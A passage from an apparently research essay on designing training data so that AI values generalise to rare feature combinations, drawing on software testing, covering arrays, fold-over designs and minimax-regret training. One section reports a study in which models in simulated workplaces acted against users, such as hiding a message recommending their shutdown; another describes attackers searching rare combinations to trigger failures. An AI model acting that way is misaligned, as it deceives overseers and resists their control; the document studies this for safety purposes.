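| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 69.7% |

Coverage falls with order in all three, as expected from the argument. But a shortage of tests cannot explain the fall for spacecraft control, where most variables were yes/no. With 7,489 tests, balanced random testing would have included each five-way setting of those yes/no variables about 234 times. Nearly half of the five-way settings were missing because the tests used some values rarely or always together, or because some combinations were impossible.

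### What a learner does with a missing combination

A learner with low-degree bias misjudges an unseen combination only if the intended values contain a further term for that combination. If 2.8 per cent of four-way terms are active, about 97 per cent of unseen quadruples need no such term. A system can therefore encounter many new combinations and misjudge only a few.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an experiment by Lanus and colleagues in which a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. This fits the claim that gaps in coverage lead to errors, but greater coverage also breaks up correlations between pairs of features. The improvement might therefore come from correcting main effects that the model had attributed to the wrong features, without involving any high-order exceptions.

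### How testing changes the order of software faults

The clearest support for the claim that developers correct low-order errors first comes from software testing. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) presents a model based on assumptions about how many conditions a program's branches contain and what share of t-way combinations testers have tried. The model closely reproduces the observed distribution of faults. At each order, it includes as a special case the standard exponential model of reliability, in which testing removes faults at a rate proportional to the number left.

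In a simplified model, a fault of order t causes a failure when t particular yes/no conditions hold. A random balanced test reveals it with probability 1/2ᵗ. If developers fix every fault they find, a fault survives n tests with probability (1 − 1/2ᵗ)ⁿ. Consider 100 faults distributed roughly like the conditions in the aircraft software described earlier, with 74 of order one and 20 of order two. For illustration, assume that the other six include four of order three and two of order four.

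| Tests run | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Total left | Order 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 93% |

After 20 tests, nearly all the remaining faults are high-order, but on average fewer than one fault is left. The share of high-order faults rises while their number falls, so most of a system's remaining failures can be high-order even if it hardly ever fails.

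The simplified model assumes that tests vary the conditions independently. If every test gives A and B the same value, a fault that needs A without B will survive any number of tests, even though its order is only two.

Real failure records are consistent with such a shift. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker observe that faults in untested software seem to have about the same distribution of orders as the branches in its code, and that testing and use then remove the easy ones. An earlier NIST presentation lists the approximate number of users of each system, which raises the same possibility. The table combines that list with the failure percentages given earlier.

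| Software | Users | Failures that need three or more conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NASA database | tens of testers | 7% |
| Medical devices | hundreds | 3% |
| Web browser | tens of millions | 24% |
| Web server | tens of millions | 30% |
| Network security | hundreds of millions | 38% |

Systems with more users generally have a larger share of high-order failures. But this comparison covers only five systems, and they differ in many other ways. Medical devices, for example, often run small embedded programs.

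Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo drew the opposite lesson from some of the same records. They found that, at every interaction order with data, failures in software still under development were harder to trigger than failures in finished products. They had expected the reverse, because the easy bugs should have been gone from finished products. They concluded that it is unsafe to assume that failures in the field always come from rare combinations.

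The disagreement depends partly on the browser and the server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo classify them as early releases still under development, whereas the presentation describes them as released products with millions of users. Both may be right, since many people can use unfinished software. A better test would follow the faults of one program through successive stages of testing.

### Whether safety training has the same effect

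Safety training resembles software testing in that developers look for bad behaviour and train the model to avoid what they find. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the failures easiest to find were already gone. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, built 11 simulated workplaces in which a language model could act against its users' wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. The first versions typically produced no such behaviour, and some needed about a dozen modifications or substantial rewriting before any appeared.

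The researchers then varied 12 circumstances independently, including whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with its users' goals. Across 23 models and 628,653 runs, models acted against their users' wishes 21 per cent of the time, although this rate reflects how hard the researchers had worked to bring out the behaviour.

The fact that a behaviour appears only after many modifications does not prove that it depends on an interaction. Järviniemi and colleagues used a model in which each circumstance adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of bad behaviour. In such a model, suppose that the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and that each of six circumstances multiplies them by four:

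| Circumstances present | Chance of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 6 | 80% |

A tester who changed one circumstance at a time would see almost no effect and might conclude that the failure needed all six. But the circumstances do not interact in log-odds. Weakening the effect of any one circumstance would make the behaviour less likely in every combination that includes it.

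Järviniemi and colleagues compared their additive model with the best possible prediction for a few combinations of language model and workplace. Once they included circumstances specific to each workplace, the additive model captured on average about half of what was predictable. Interactions could account for some of the rest, but so could factors missing from the model. In one workplace, for example, the random choice of which transcripts the language model had to review made a large difference. The researchers ran an exploratory test of a few two-way interactions, found nothing significant, and did not look further.

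In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) directly studied the failures that remain after a model passes simpler tests, though with questions about images instead of values. They applied 20 changes to each image, such as blurring it, and 20 to the wording of each question, such as adding spelling mistakes, then tested all 400 pairings of an image change with a wording change. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question was misspelled, but "brown" when both changes were made.

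| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly without changes | 1,072 | 1,134 |
| Failed at least one single change | 532 | 476 |
| Passed all 40 single changes | 540 | 658 |
| Passed these but failed a combination | 155 | 170 |

More than a quarter of the questions that passed every test of one change failed under some combination of changes, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90 per cent recurred. But single changes had already caused failures on about three times as many questions, in a tenth as many tests. Combinations cause most failures only after all questions with simpler failures have been removed, and developers of real systems seldom manage that.

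The order of the remaining failures depends on how the features are defined. Wan and Wang also treated the type and strength of the image change and of the question change as four separate features, and used sets of 25 tests that included every pair of settings. On average, these sets found only 53 per cent of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57 per cent for Qwen3-VL. The rest failed only when three or four settings coincided. If the features are instead "this version of the image" and "this version of the question", the same failures have order two. Because the results were only pass or fail, a blur and a misspelling that each made a question slightly harder could also have caused a failure through their added effects, without interacting.

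Fixing one faulty line of code usually leaves the other faults as they were, but safety training changes weights that the model uses in many situations. A correction can therefore remove failures that nobody has tested for, including high-order ones. It can also leave bad behaviour that appears only with a particular cue, as in the experiments on conditional misalignment. The cue there was usually a single feature of the prompt, so correction had raised the order of the trigger only slightly.

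Safety training also does not reliably find simple errors first. Testing the CoinRun agents on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have shown that they valued the wrong feature. If safety tests have the same correlations as the training data, a main effect attached to the wrong feature can remain after many high-order errors have been corrected.

### Expected harm at each order

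We can combine these considerations by writing the expected harm from errors of order t as

H(t) = M(t) × a(t) × u(t) × s(t) × q(t),

where

- M(t) is the number of possible terms;
- a(t) is the chance that a term is active;
- u(t) is the chance that training lacked the relevant combination;
- s(t) is the size of the resulting error;
- q(t) is how often the combination occurs in deployment.

The starting case has 20 independent features, each present 5 per cent of the time in both the 10,000 training examples and deployment. It uses Li's activity rates and assumes that the learner ignores every active term whose features never all occurred together in training, and that each such error is equally harmful. For order three, this gives 78 × 0.29 × 0.000125, or about 2,800 errors per million situations. The table changes one assumption at a time.

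| Assumptions | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 2,800 | 800 |
| 1,000 training examples | 4,300 | 8,600 | 840 |
| 100,000 training examples | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Four-way errors four times as harmful | 0 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| One aliased pair of features | 5,000 | 2,800 | 800 |

Errors of order one are close to zero in every row. The last row adds two features that always coincided in training but differ in 1 per cent of deployment situations. There is an even chance that the system learned to value the wrong one. In that row, "order two" refers to the unseen combination of features, since the mistake is in the main effects. This single correlation causes more harm than all the missing three-way and four-way terms combined.

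In the starting case, harm peaks at order three because the data begin to become scarce there. Going from order three to order four multiplies the number of terms by 4.25 but makes each combination 20 times rarer. Going from order four to order five multiplies the number of terms by only 3.2 and again makes each combination 20 times rarer. Harm therefore falls with each further order, unless higher-order terms are active much more often or are much more harmful.

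More data shifts the peak in harm to higher orders and reduces the total harm. With 100,000 examples, nearly all the harm comes from order four, but the total is only about an eighth of what it was in the starting case. The prediction that failures will move to higher orders is therefore most plausible for a system with abundant, varied data, which also has the fewest failures.

The absolute numbers mean little. Li measured activity in ±1 coding, whereas the formula concerns exceptions that occur when several features are all present, which are terms in 0/1 coding. The rates come from engineering and stop at order four. The formula also treats its factors as independent, although the rarest combinations may also be the most serious. Comparing the rows is more useful, and shows that order four overtakes order three only if its errors are more than three and a half times as harmful, training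 covers nearly all the triples, or deployment makes rare combinations much more common.

### When a model treats a conjunction as one concept

These calculations use features from a developer's list, but a capable model may represent several of them as one concept. Valid consent, for instance, requires that a person agrees, is competent, understands what they are agreeing to and is free from coercion. A model that already has this concept can learn a rule about it as a main effect, even though the rule has order four in the developer's features.

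Whether the concept also solves the problem of missing examples depends on how it combines its features. If four independent features each occur in 5 per cent of cases, a concept that requires all four is as rare as the four-way combination, with 0.06 expected examples in 10,000. The model must have learned such a concept elsewhere and must recognize that it applies in the new case. A concept that requires only one of the four occurs in 18.5 per cent of cases, or about 1,855 examples. Two such concepts occur together about 344 times, compared with 25 times for a given pair of the original features. Concepts that group alternatives together, such as "ground for access", therefore help more with rare combinations.

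Researchers have begun to measure test coverage in terms of learned features. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into a small set of variables, and measure how well tests cover combinations of those variables. *RACC* (2026) uses a sample of harmful prompts to identify a language model's internal representations of safety concepts, and bases six coverage measures on them. Neither approach can reveal a missing combination if the learned representation omits one of the features involved.

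Learned concepts may also replace many high-order errors with one low-order error. Suppose that a model has learned "the person agreed" where it should have learned "the person validly consented". Of the 16 settings of the four features, eight include agreement but only one amounts to valid consent, so the model is wrong in seven. A developer testing the model would see failures in seven different combinations, with one, two or all three of the other conditions missing. In terms of the model's own features, these failures are a single mistake in a main effect, like the one in CoinRun. As a model gets better at forming concepts, its remaining failures will depend more on whether it has formed the right ones.

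### Rare combinations in deployment and under attack

Rare combinations do little harm in the starting case because deployment resembles training. A quadruple of features that are each present 5 per cent of the time occurs once in 160,000 situations, though it would come up about 60 times a day in a system handling ten million daily requests. If the system moves to a setting where each of the four features is present half of the time, such as an emergency department, the same quadruple occurs in one situation in 16. If all 20 features became this common, the expected number of errors in each situation would be 2.8 at order three and 8.0 at order four, and orders above four could matter even more.

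An attacker can have the same effect by choosing the circumstances. Someone who varies the features at random, regardless of how often they occur naturally, needs on average 16 attempts to produce a particular combination of four features and 64 for a particular combination of six. In ordinary use, that combination of six would occur once in 64 million situations. An attacker does not need to know which combinations are missing from training, as long as successful attempts are easy to recognize.

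Kuhn, Simos and Kacker make a similar point about the simulated network that locks up under certain settings. They rate the risk of an accidental lock-up as low, but the risk from an attacker as much higher. They understate the accidental risk because they divide the 14 lock-ups found in 752 tests by the more than 31 million possible settings, most of which they never tried. Random sets of 752 tests found between ten and 13 lock-ups on average, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of all settings cause one. The risk from an attacker is still higher, because an attacker can keep trying settings until one causes a lock-up and then reuse it.

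However, attackers do not always need a high-order combination. A failure that takes only one unfamiliar feature is the easiest to find and repeat, so attackers have reason to look for high-order combinations mainly after developers have fixed the simpler failures. Developers can search for these combinations in the same way. A particular quadruple that would appear once in 160,000 examples of natural data appears about once in 16 test cases when developers balance the features.

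## Which additional training cases constrain values most

Balancing the features makes rare combinations common, but a developer with a fixed budget has other options, each of which removes a different uncertainty. New cases can separate two features that have always occurred together, show how features already known to matter interact, or cover situations in which the system does badly.

### Separating features that coincide

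A defining relation summarises the aliases in a set of cases by listing which products of features stay constant. In the four medical-record cases where an odd number of the three features are yes, the product ABC is always +1. Statisticians write this as I = ABC, where I is a column of ones. Any feature multiplied by itself is 1, so multiplying both sides by A gives A = BC. NIST finds the other aliases, B = AC and C = AB, in the same way.

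A fold-over design adds the mirror image of each case, with every feature reversed. This changes the sign of each feature but not the product of any two. In the four original cases, the apparent coefficient of A is 1/4, the sum of the true coefficients of A and BC. In the four mirror images, it is 1/2, the true coefficient of A minus that of BC. The average of the two is 3/8, the true coefficient of A, and half their difference is −1/8, the true coefficient of BC.

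Folding over completes the set of eight cells when there are three features, but with more features the developer has to choose which confounded effects to separate. The notes for BIOE 498, a university course, describe an experiment that tests six features in eight cases by setting D = AB, E = AC and F = BC. The table shows two ways to add eight more cases.

| Features reversed | Effects cleared of two-way aliases | Aliases that remain |
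|---|---|---|
| All six | All six main effects | Two-way interactions with each other, such as AB with EF |
| Only D | D and its five two-way interactions | Other main effects with two-way interactions, such as A with CE |

A full fold-over cannot separate two features that always coincide. If every clinician has consent and nobody else does, the defining relation is I = AB. Reversing every feature turns a clinician with consent into a non-clinician without it, which the data already contain. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example in which the hotter runs of a chemical process always use less catalyst. Their mirror images are cooler runs with more catalyst, which are also in the data.

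The developer must instead reverse one feature and leave the other alone, as when experimenters moved the coin but not the end of the level. Pairs of features that coincide are easy to find if both features are on the developer's list, since 20 features form only 190 pairs and a computer can check how often the two features in each pair differ.

### Covering every pair of settings

A developer who does not suspect any particular pair of features might try to cover every pair. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the smallest number of cases, n, that can include all four combinations of settings for every pair of k yes/no features. It is the smallest n for which C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) is at least k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Seven cases cover up to 15 features and eight cover up to 35,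 so 20 features need eight cases.

In the array's first case, every feature is no. Across the other seven, each feature is yes in a different set of four cases. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so at least one case has both features. Because the sets are different, one case has the first feature without the second, and another has the second without the first. The array's first case has neither.

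*Covering arrays*, from the documentation for the mathematics program SageMath, includes an array of exactly this size for 20 features. The program can build such arrays for up to 24,310 features, for which the formula gives only 18 cases. Covering higher-order interactions takes more cases, but the number remains manageable. Lawrence and colleagues report that 24 cases can cover every four-way setting of 12 features.

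Eight cases can show that a system makes mistakes, but they cannot determine the value of each pair of features. A value function of 20 features with no terms above order two has 211 unknown coefficients: a constant, 20 main effects and 190 two-way interactions. Each distinct case supplies one equation, so determining all the coefficients requires at least 211 distinct cases. Eight cases leave at least 203 coefficients undetermined, and repeating them adds no equations.

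Each case contains 190 pair settings at once, so if a reviewer says that the assistant should refuse a request, the reason could be any of those settings, a single feature, or a larger combination. A software tester can investigate a surprising failure by changing one condition at a time, but a network in training receives only the label and may memorize the whole case.

A set of 211 cases determines all the coefficients: the baseline case, the 20 cases that differ from it in one feature, and the 190 that differ in two. But each interaction estimate then depends on only four labels. If each label has an error with standard deviation σ, the estimate has an error of 2σ. With 400 cases in which the features are balanced and independent, every case contributes to every estimate, and the error falls to about 0.3σ, provided that there are no higher-order terms.

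Repeating the same case is still useful. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that differences between repeats measure the noise correctly whatever the true function is. Without this measure, a developer cannot tell an unexplained interaction from reviewers' inconsistency.

How often a combination appears also affects how neural networks generalize. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy on new combinations fell as the frequencies of components, or of pairs of components, shifted between data sets. Biased sampling caused part of this loss by producing fewer distinct combinations, but the shift still lowered accuracy after a correction for this.

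### Looking where main effects have appeared

A developer can use heredity to avoid estimating all 190 two-way interactions, by first finding the features with main effects and then collecting cases that vary those features together. If eight of the 20 features have main effects, they form 28 pairs and 56 triples, compared with 190 and 1,140 for all 20. All 256 combinations of the eight fit within a budget of 1,000 cases.

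Looking only at those 28 pairs would miss about a third of the active two-way interactions, based on Li's heredity rates. It would also miss the same-hospital rule, which has no main effects.

How the developer screens the features also matters. Fraud has no effect without a promise, so changing one feature at a time from an ordinary case with no promise would suggest that fraud is irrelevant. In balanced cases, half of the frauds involve a promise, so fraud has a clear main effect. An exception that reverses a yes/no decision when k features are all present changes each of their main effects by 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. With 500 balanced cases, the standard error of a main effect is at most about 0.045. An exception that depends on four features shifts their main effects by 0.125, which will usually be noticeable, but one that depends on six shifts them by only 0.031, which will usually be too small to distinguish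 from noise.

Stallrich and colleagues warn that poor screening in the first stage makes interactions harder to find in the second. Their experiment on producing ethylene had eight features but only 20 runs, far fewer than the 45 coefficients in a model with curvature and two-way interactions. They used a fold-over so that neither curvature nor two-way interactions could distort the estimates of the main effects. In simulations, their designs performed at least as well as traditional ones when sparsity and hierarchy held, and much better when they didn't.

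### Training on the cases an agent handles worst

The methods so far choose the new cases in advance or in two stages. An adaptive method can keep choosing cases based on what the system has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies one that looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent earns in a level and the most that any agent could earn there.

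If a mouse in a maze always runs to the corner where it usually finds cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Minimax-regret training pairs the agent with an adversary that chooses levels with high regret. The agent trains on those levels until it no longer benefits from pursuing the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about this method and ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training may stop within a small margin ε of the best achievable result.

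Ordinary training can accept an agent that always pursues the wrong goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Such an agent loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training may therefore accept it. If the share of distinguishing levels rises to β in deployment, the agent's average loss can exceed βC. With α = 1 per cent, ε = 2 per cent, β = 100 per cent and C = 0.9, an agent that loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward in training could lose more than 90 per cent in deployment.

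**Minimax-regret training cannot fail in this way.** The agent observes which level it is in, so an ideal agent could act perfectly in every level and have no regret. Any agent within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average loss is at most ε for any mixture of the available levels, however rare some of them were originally.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary can create or find distinguishing levels, the reward is correct in those levels, and training gets close to the ideal, which current methods don't always do. The result about ordinary training shows only that failure is possible, because it doesn't model which of the acceptable agents a neural network will learn.

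Experiments in three kinds of grid maze tested how much the adversary helps. In one the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and in the third the agent collected keys to open chests. Ordinary training needed about 10 per cent distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze. (In CoinRun, 2 per cent had removed about two thirds of the failures.) In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent, and some with less.

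The most capable adversary both replayed and edited levels, and used an algorithm to calculate the best possible reward. It succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create them.

A more realistic version estimated the best possible reward from the highest score so far. In the maze with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. Levels with few chests rarely produced a high score by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could do there. This is a serious difficulty for training values, because regret in a moral dilemma depends on knowing the right answer, and people may be least certain of it in the unusual cases that an adversary would find.

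### Cases on which equally good models disagree

A developer can look for informative cases without knowing the right answer in advance. For example, if one model shares records with clinicians and another shares them when there is consent, they give different answers for clinicians without consent and for non-clinicians with consent. A reviewer's answer to either case rules out one model. If all sixteen rules that fit the assistant's data are still possible, labeling each new cell halves the number, so four correct labels identify the rule.

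This approach is known as query by committee. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* compares it with other ways of selecting cases on six data sets. The committee contains three kinds of classifier, and the method selects the cases with the highest average uncertainty across them for labeling. Query by committee came first in seven trials, more than any other method. A method that combined one model's uncertainty with the number of missing feature combinations in each case came first in six.

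The cases that help one model may not help another. The same paper reviews earlier research in which data chosen because one model was uncertain about it sometimes transferred poorly to other models. In one study, randomly chosen data transferred better. A developer who plans to replace the model may therefore gain more from cases that separate features than from cases the current model is uncertain about.

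Disagreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that every model makes. If learners with low-degree bias have never seen a reaffirmed promise, they will all treat it as void, and the committee will agree on the wrong answer. The method is better at revealing that training has not distinguished two single features, provided that at least one model relies on each. Meeting that condition may take many models, since only one of the 512 white-line agents was an exception.

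### Collection patterns for robots

In robotics, people must rearrange the scene for each new combination, so researchers have compared ways to use a fixed amount of data-collection effort. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced several patterns for choosing which combinations to collect. The table shows them for two features with four settings each, such as four forks and four table heights.

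| Pattern | Combinations collected |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1-1, 2-2, 3-3, 4-4 |
| L | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 2-1, 3-1, 4-1 |
| Stair | 1-1, 2-1, 2-2, 3-2, 3-3, 4-3, 4-4 |
| Random | Random combinations, without repeats |
| Complete | All 16 |

In the Diagonal pattern, the two features always change together, so their effects can't be separated. The L pattern changes one feature at a time from a baseline, which separates the effects but never includes a case where both features differ from the baseline. The Stair pattern also changes one feature at a time, but keeps each change when it makes the next, so it separates the effects across a wider variety of combinations.

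Gao and colleagues first tested the patterns in simulation, with ten settings of each feature. When two features varied, Stair, L and Diagonal performed nearly as well as Complete after 20 changes to the scene, whereas Complete needed 100. When five features varied, Complete would have needed 100,000 demonstrations, and only Stair clearly beat Random.

They then trained a real robot to put a fork in a container, using 160 demonstrations for each pattern. Five features varied, including the type of fork and the height of the table. Some versions also learned from BridgeData V2, a large existing collection of robot demonstrations.

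| Pattern | Existing data | Success with new pairs, same kitchen | Success in two new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair | yes | not tested | 31/40 |
| L | yes | 59/90 | 24/40 |
| No variation | yes | 22/90 | 1/40 |
| Stair | no | not tested | 0/40 |
| L | no | 28/90 | 11/40 |

Varied demonstrations and existing data both helped, but neither was enough alone. The robot combined features best when at least one of them affected only how the scene looked. It succeeded in eight of nine new combinations of fork type and table texture, but only two of nine combinations of fork position and table height. Position and height both change how the robot must move to grasp the fork, so they are more likely to interact. A developer can save effort by skipping combinations of features that act separately, but should cover those whose features change each other's effects.

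In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured which features of an instruction a robot neglects and used the results to choose its training data. They trained robot models on instructions in which two features always coincided, such as blue with star and red with cup. Then they asked for a blue cup when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup. The object the robot reached for showed whether it was following colour or object type.

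They measure dominance as (N₁ − N₂)/(N₁ + N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of attempts that followed the first and second feature. One model scored 57.3 per cent for colour over object, so about 79 per cent of the counted attempts followed colour. Across six models, colour usually dominated, followed by object, position, verb and size, although one model departed from this order. A language model classified the videos of the attempts and agreed with people on 88.7 per cent of a sample of 80.

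Qi and colleagues then designed a pattern called V, which contains the diagonal, the combinations one step off it, and a column in which one feature changes while the other stays fixed. They use the ranking of neglected features to choose which column to add. They tested the pattern on a real robot with 16 instructions in each task, making 48 attempts with each trained model.

| Task and number of demonstrations | L | Random | V |
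|---|---|---|---|
| Buns, 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Buns, 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Pizza, 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Cups, 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

V beat Random by an average of 16 percentage points. The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table gives 16.2. With 48 attempts in each cell, most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The combined difference, 119 successes out of 192 against 88 out of 192, is much harder to explain by chance, although each figure comes from a single trained model.

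On the bun task with 100 demonstrations, V also beat complete coverage by a large margin. Complete coverage left only about six demonstrations for each instruction, which the researchers suggest was too few to learn any of them reliably. So spreading a small number of demonstrations over every combination can be worse than concentrating them on a well-chosen subset.

Knowing which feature the robot neglects does not always help. In a simulated task that varied verb and size, V succeeded 51 per cent of the time and Random 68 per cent. Qi and colleagues attribute V's lower success rate to the difficulty of judging size, which depends on comparing objects. More examples of a neglected feature help less if the model cannot represent that feature well.

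### What deployment contains and training lacks

Developers with records of real use can calculate set-difference coverage, the share of feature combinations in those records that are missing from the training data. Cody and colleagues used this measure to compare two sets of digits. It does not count the many combinations that are possible in theory but never occur in practice.

New pairs of features predicted errors well for individual images but poorly for whole data sets. Accuracy was lower on images with a new pair at every angle tested, including the 45 degrees described earlier. At 15 degrees, it was 81 per cent for those images and 96 per cent for the rest. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, overall accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that were new stayed between 5 and 10 per cent. The share of training pairs missing from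 the rotated images did rise steadily, from 4 to 28 per cent.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, extended the test to six data sets and three kinds of classifier. They also used the reverse measure and compared cases that a classifier got right with cases it got wrong. The two groups differed in all but one combination of data set and classifier, but the size of the difference varied greatly between data sets. Describing the data with learned features improved the measure in 10 of 18 comparisons and worsened it in 3.

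Group size could produce much of this difference. Classifiers usually make fewer errors than correct predictions, and a smaller group contains fewer combinations, so the group of errors will lack more of the training combinations even if errors occur at random. Cody and Freeman found that the difference grew with the classifier's accuracy, as we would expect if group size were responsible.

In 2019, Li, Ma and colleagues criticised coverage measures for neural networks, arguing that most possible combinations are unnatural inputs designed to cause errors and that coverage did not correlate with errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues reply that set-difference coverage compares only natural data sets and does correlate with errors. They answer the first criticism better than the second, because Li and colleagues measured coverage of the network's internal units, not of features of the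 data.

Training only on missing combinations may also work poorly. Cody and colleagues tried to adapt their classifier to digits rotated by 60 degrees or more. Further training only on images with new pairs did not improve its accuracy, and adding 50 or 100 such images to a random sample made the results worse. Adding images from the same general region as the new pairs helped. A developer who finds a gap should therefore add a range of ordinary and unusual cases around it, not only the most unusual ones.

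### Features that nobody listed

The most serious objection to designing training data is that a system may have learned to value something that is not on the designer's list of features. Fold-overs, covering arrays, heredity and set-difference coverage all start from such a list. For example, Cody and colleagues' coverage measure for digits did not correlate with errors when it left out the one feature that reflected rotation.

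The objection is weaker than it first appears for wrongly learned main effects, because a developer can separate an intended feature from its rivals without knowing what the rivals are. Suppose the developer takes real cases, changes only whether the patient has consented, and asks reviewers for the right decision in each version. Consent then no longer coincides with any other feature, whether or not the developer has listed it. Similarly, a yellow gem that earned no reward would have discouraged the maze agent from valuing yellow, even if nobody had realised that the agent was responding to a single colour channel.

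This works only if nothing else in the case changes. A language model that rewrites cases may also make them longer or more formal, so the style changes along with consent. Editing half of the cases from consent to no consent, and the other half from no consent to consent, makes the edited style equally common in both groups.

Missing features that *should* matter are harder to deal with. If nobody has thought about violent former partners, the designed cases will not mention them, and reviewers will approve requests they should refuse. Real cases with their full details can reveal the omission, which balancing 20 other features cannot do, if reviewers may give reasons that are not on the developer's list. Disagreement between models can also draw attention to such cases without identifying the feature, but only if the models respond to it differently.

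Minimax-regret training does not need a list of wrong goals either, but it can only find situations that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one if its generator can produce them. It also needs a reviewer who recognises the mistake or a reward that penalises it.

### Dividing 1,000 cases

Suppose that a developer can add 1,000 labelled cases to the training data of an assistant with 20 known yes/no features. The allocation below rests on these assumptions:

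- Every combination of the features is possible, and the developer can set each feature independently.
- Five separate pairs of features always coincide in the existing data.
- Eight features turn out to have main effects.
- Reviewers give the correct decision nine times out of ten, with independent errors.
- The assistant learns from the new cases instead of memorizing them.

| Cases | How the developer chooses them | Uncertainty they reduce |
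|---|---|---|
| 200 | Real cases edited to separate the five coinciding pairs | Which feature in each pair matters |
| 400 | All 20 features balanced and independent | Main effects and two-way interactions |
| 256 | Every combination of the eight features with main effects | Higher-order interactions among the eight |
| 100 | Cases on which retrained copies of the assistant disagree | Rules that still fit all the data |
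| 44 | Cases around combinations found in deployment but not in training | Gaps that users actually encounter |

The first 200 cases provide 20 for each missing setting, such as "clinician without consent", which is enough to check whether the answer depends on a third feature. If ten of the 20 involve an emergency and ten do not, the reviewers' majority answer for each group will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In the medical example, the developer would learn that a clinician without consent may see the record only in an emergency.

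Separating coinciding features deserves priority because it takes few training cases. In the earlier calculation of expected harm, one coinciding pair caused 5,000 errors per million situations, and all the missing three-way and four-way terms together caused 3,600. If 40 cases separate the pair and 400 balanced cases fix the missing terms, each separating case removes an average of 125 errors per million situations, compared with nine for each balanced case.

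In the 400 balanced cases, each combination of values for two features appears about 100 times, each combination for three features about 50 times, and each combination for four features about 25 times. The cases also cover interactions between the eight important features and the other 12, which a search based on heredity would miss.

Folding over all 400 would be a mistake. The 200 mirrored pairs would give 200 equations for the 20 main effects and another 200 for the constant and the 190 two-way interactions. The second set would have only nine more equations than unknowns, which leaves almost nothing to average out the noise. For the same reason, Stallrich and colleagues recommend adding cases that are not mirror images when a fold-over becomes large.

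The 256 combinations of the eight features can be added only after the balanced cases have shown which features matter. They include each setting of any four of these features 16 times, but each complete combination only once. Because one label in ten is wrong, they provide little evidence about exceptions that require seven or eight conditions. Only the balanced cases provide evidence about the 1,084 triples that include at least one of the other 12 features.

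A request with 20 balanced features has ten of them on average. If each is an unusual circumstance, such as an emergency or a fraud, the request will seem absurd and reviewers may struggle to judge it. Including each circumstance a quarter of the time reduces the average to five, but the 400 cases would then contain a particular set of three circumstances about six times and a particular set of four only once or twice. The developer would have to choose between plausible cases and adequate coverage of exceptions that depend on four circumstances, or build cases for the most dangerous sets of four by hand.

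## Teaching principles where cases cannot all be demonstrated

A developer can build cases by hand for only a few combinations of features. The alternative is to teach a model the principle behind the cases and hope it applies the principle to combinations that no example shows. Some developers have written such principles down, including Anthropic in Claude's constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec.

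### Tie-breakers and concepts

A principle could break ties between simple rules that fit the examples equally well. Suppose a system assigns crews to voyages, and in every training example the cheapest crew is also the right choice under a fairness charter. Let P be 1 for the cheapest crew and C be 1 for the right choice under the charter, with both 0 otherwise, and let the learned value of a crew be pP + cC. If the chosen crew must score 1, any weights with p + c = 1 fit the examples.

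Suppose also that training minimizes p²/a + c²/b, where a is the salience of price and b is the salience of the charter. Then c = b/(a + b). If the two were equally salient at first, documents that made the charter nine times as salient as price would raise c from 0.5 to 0.9.

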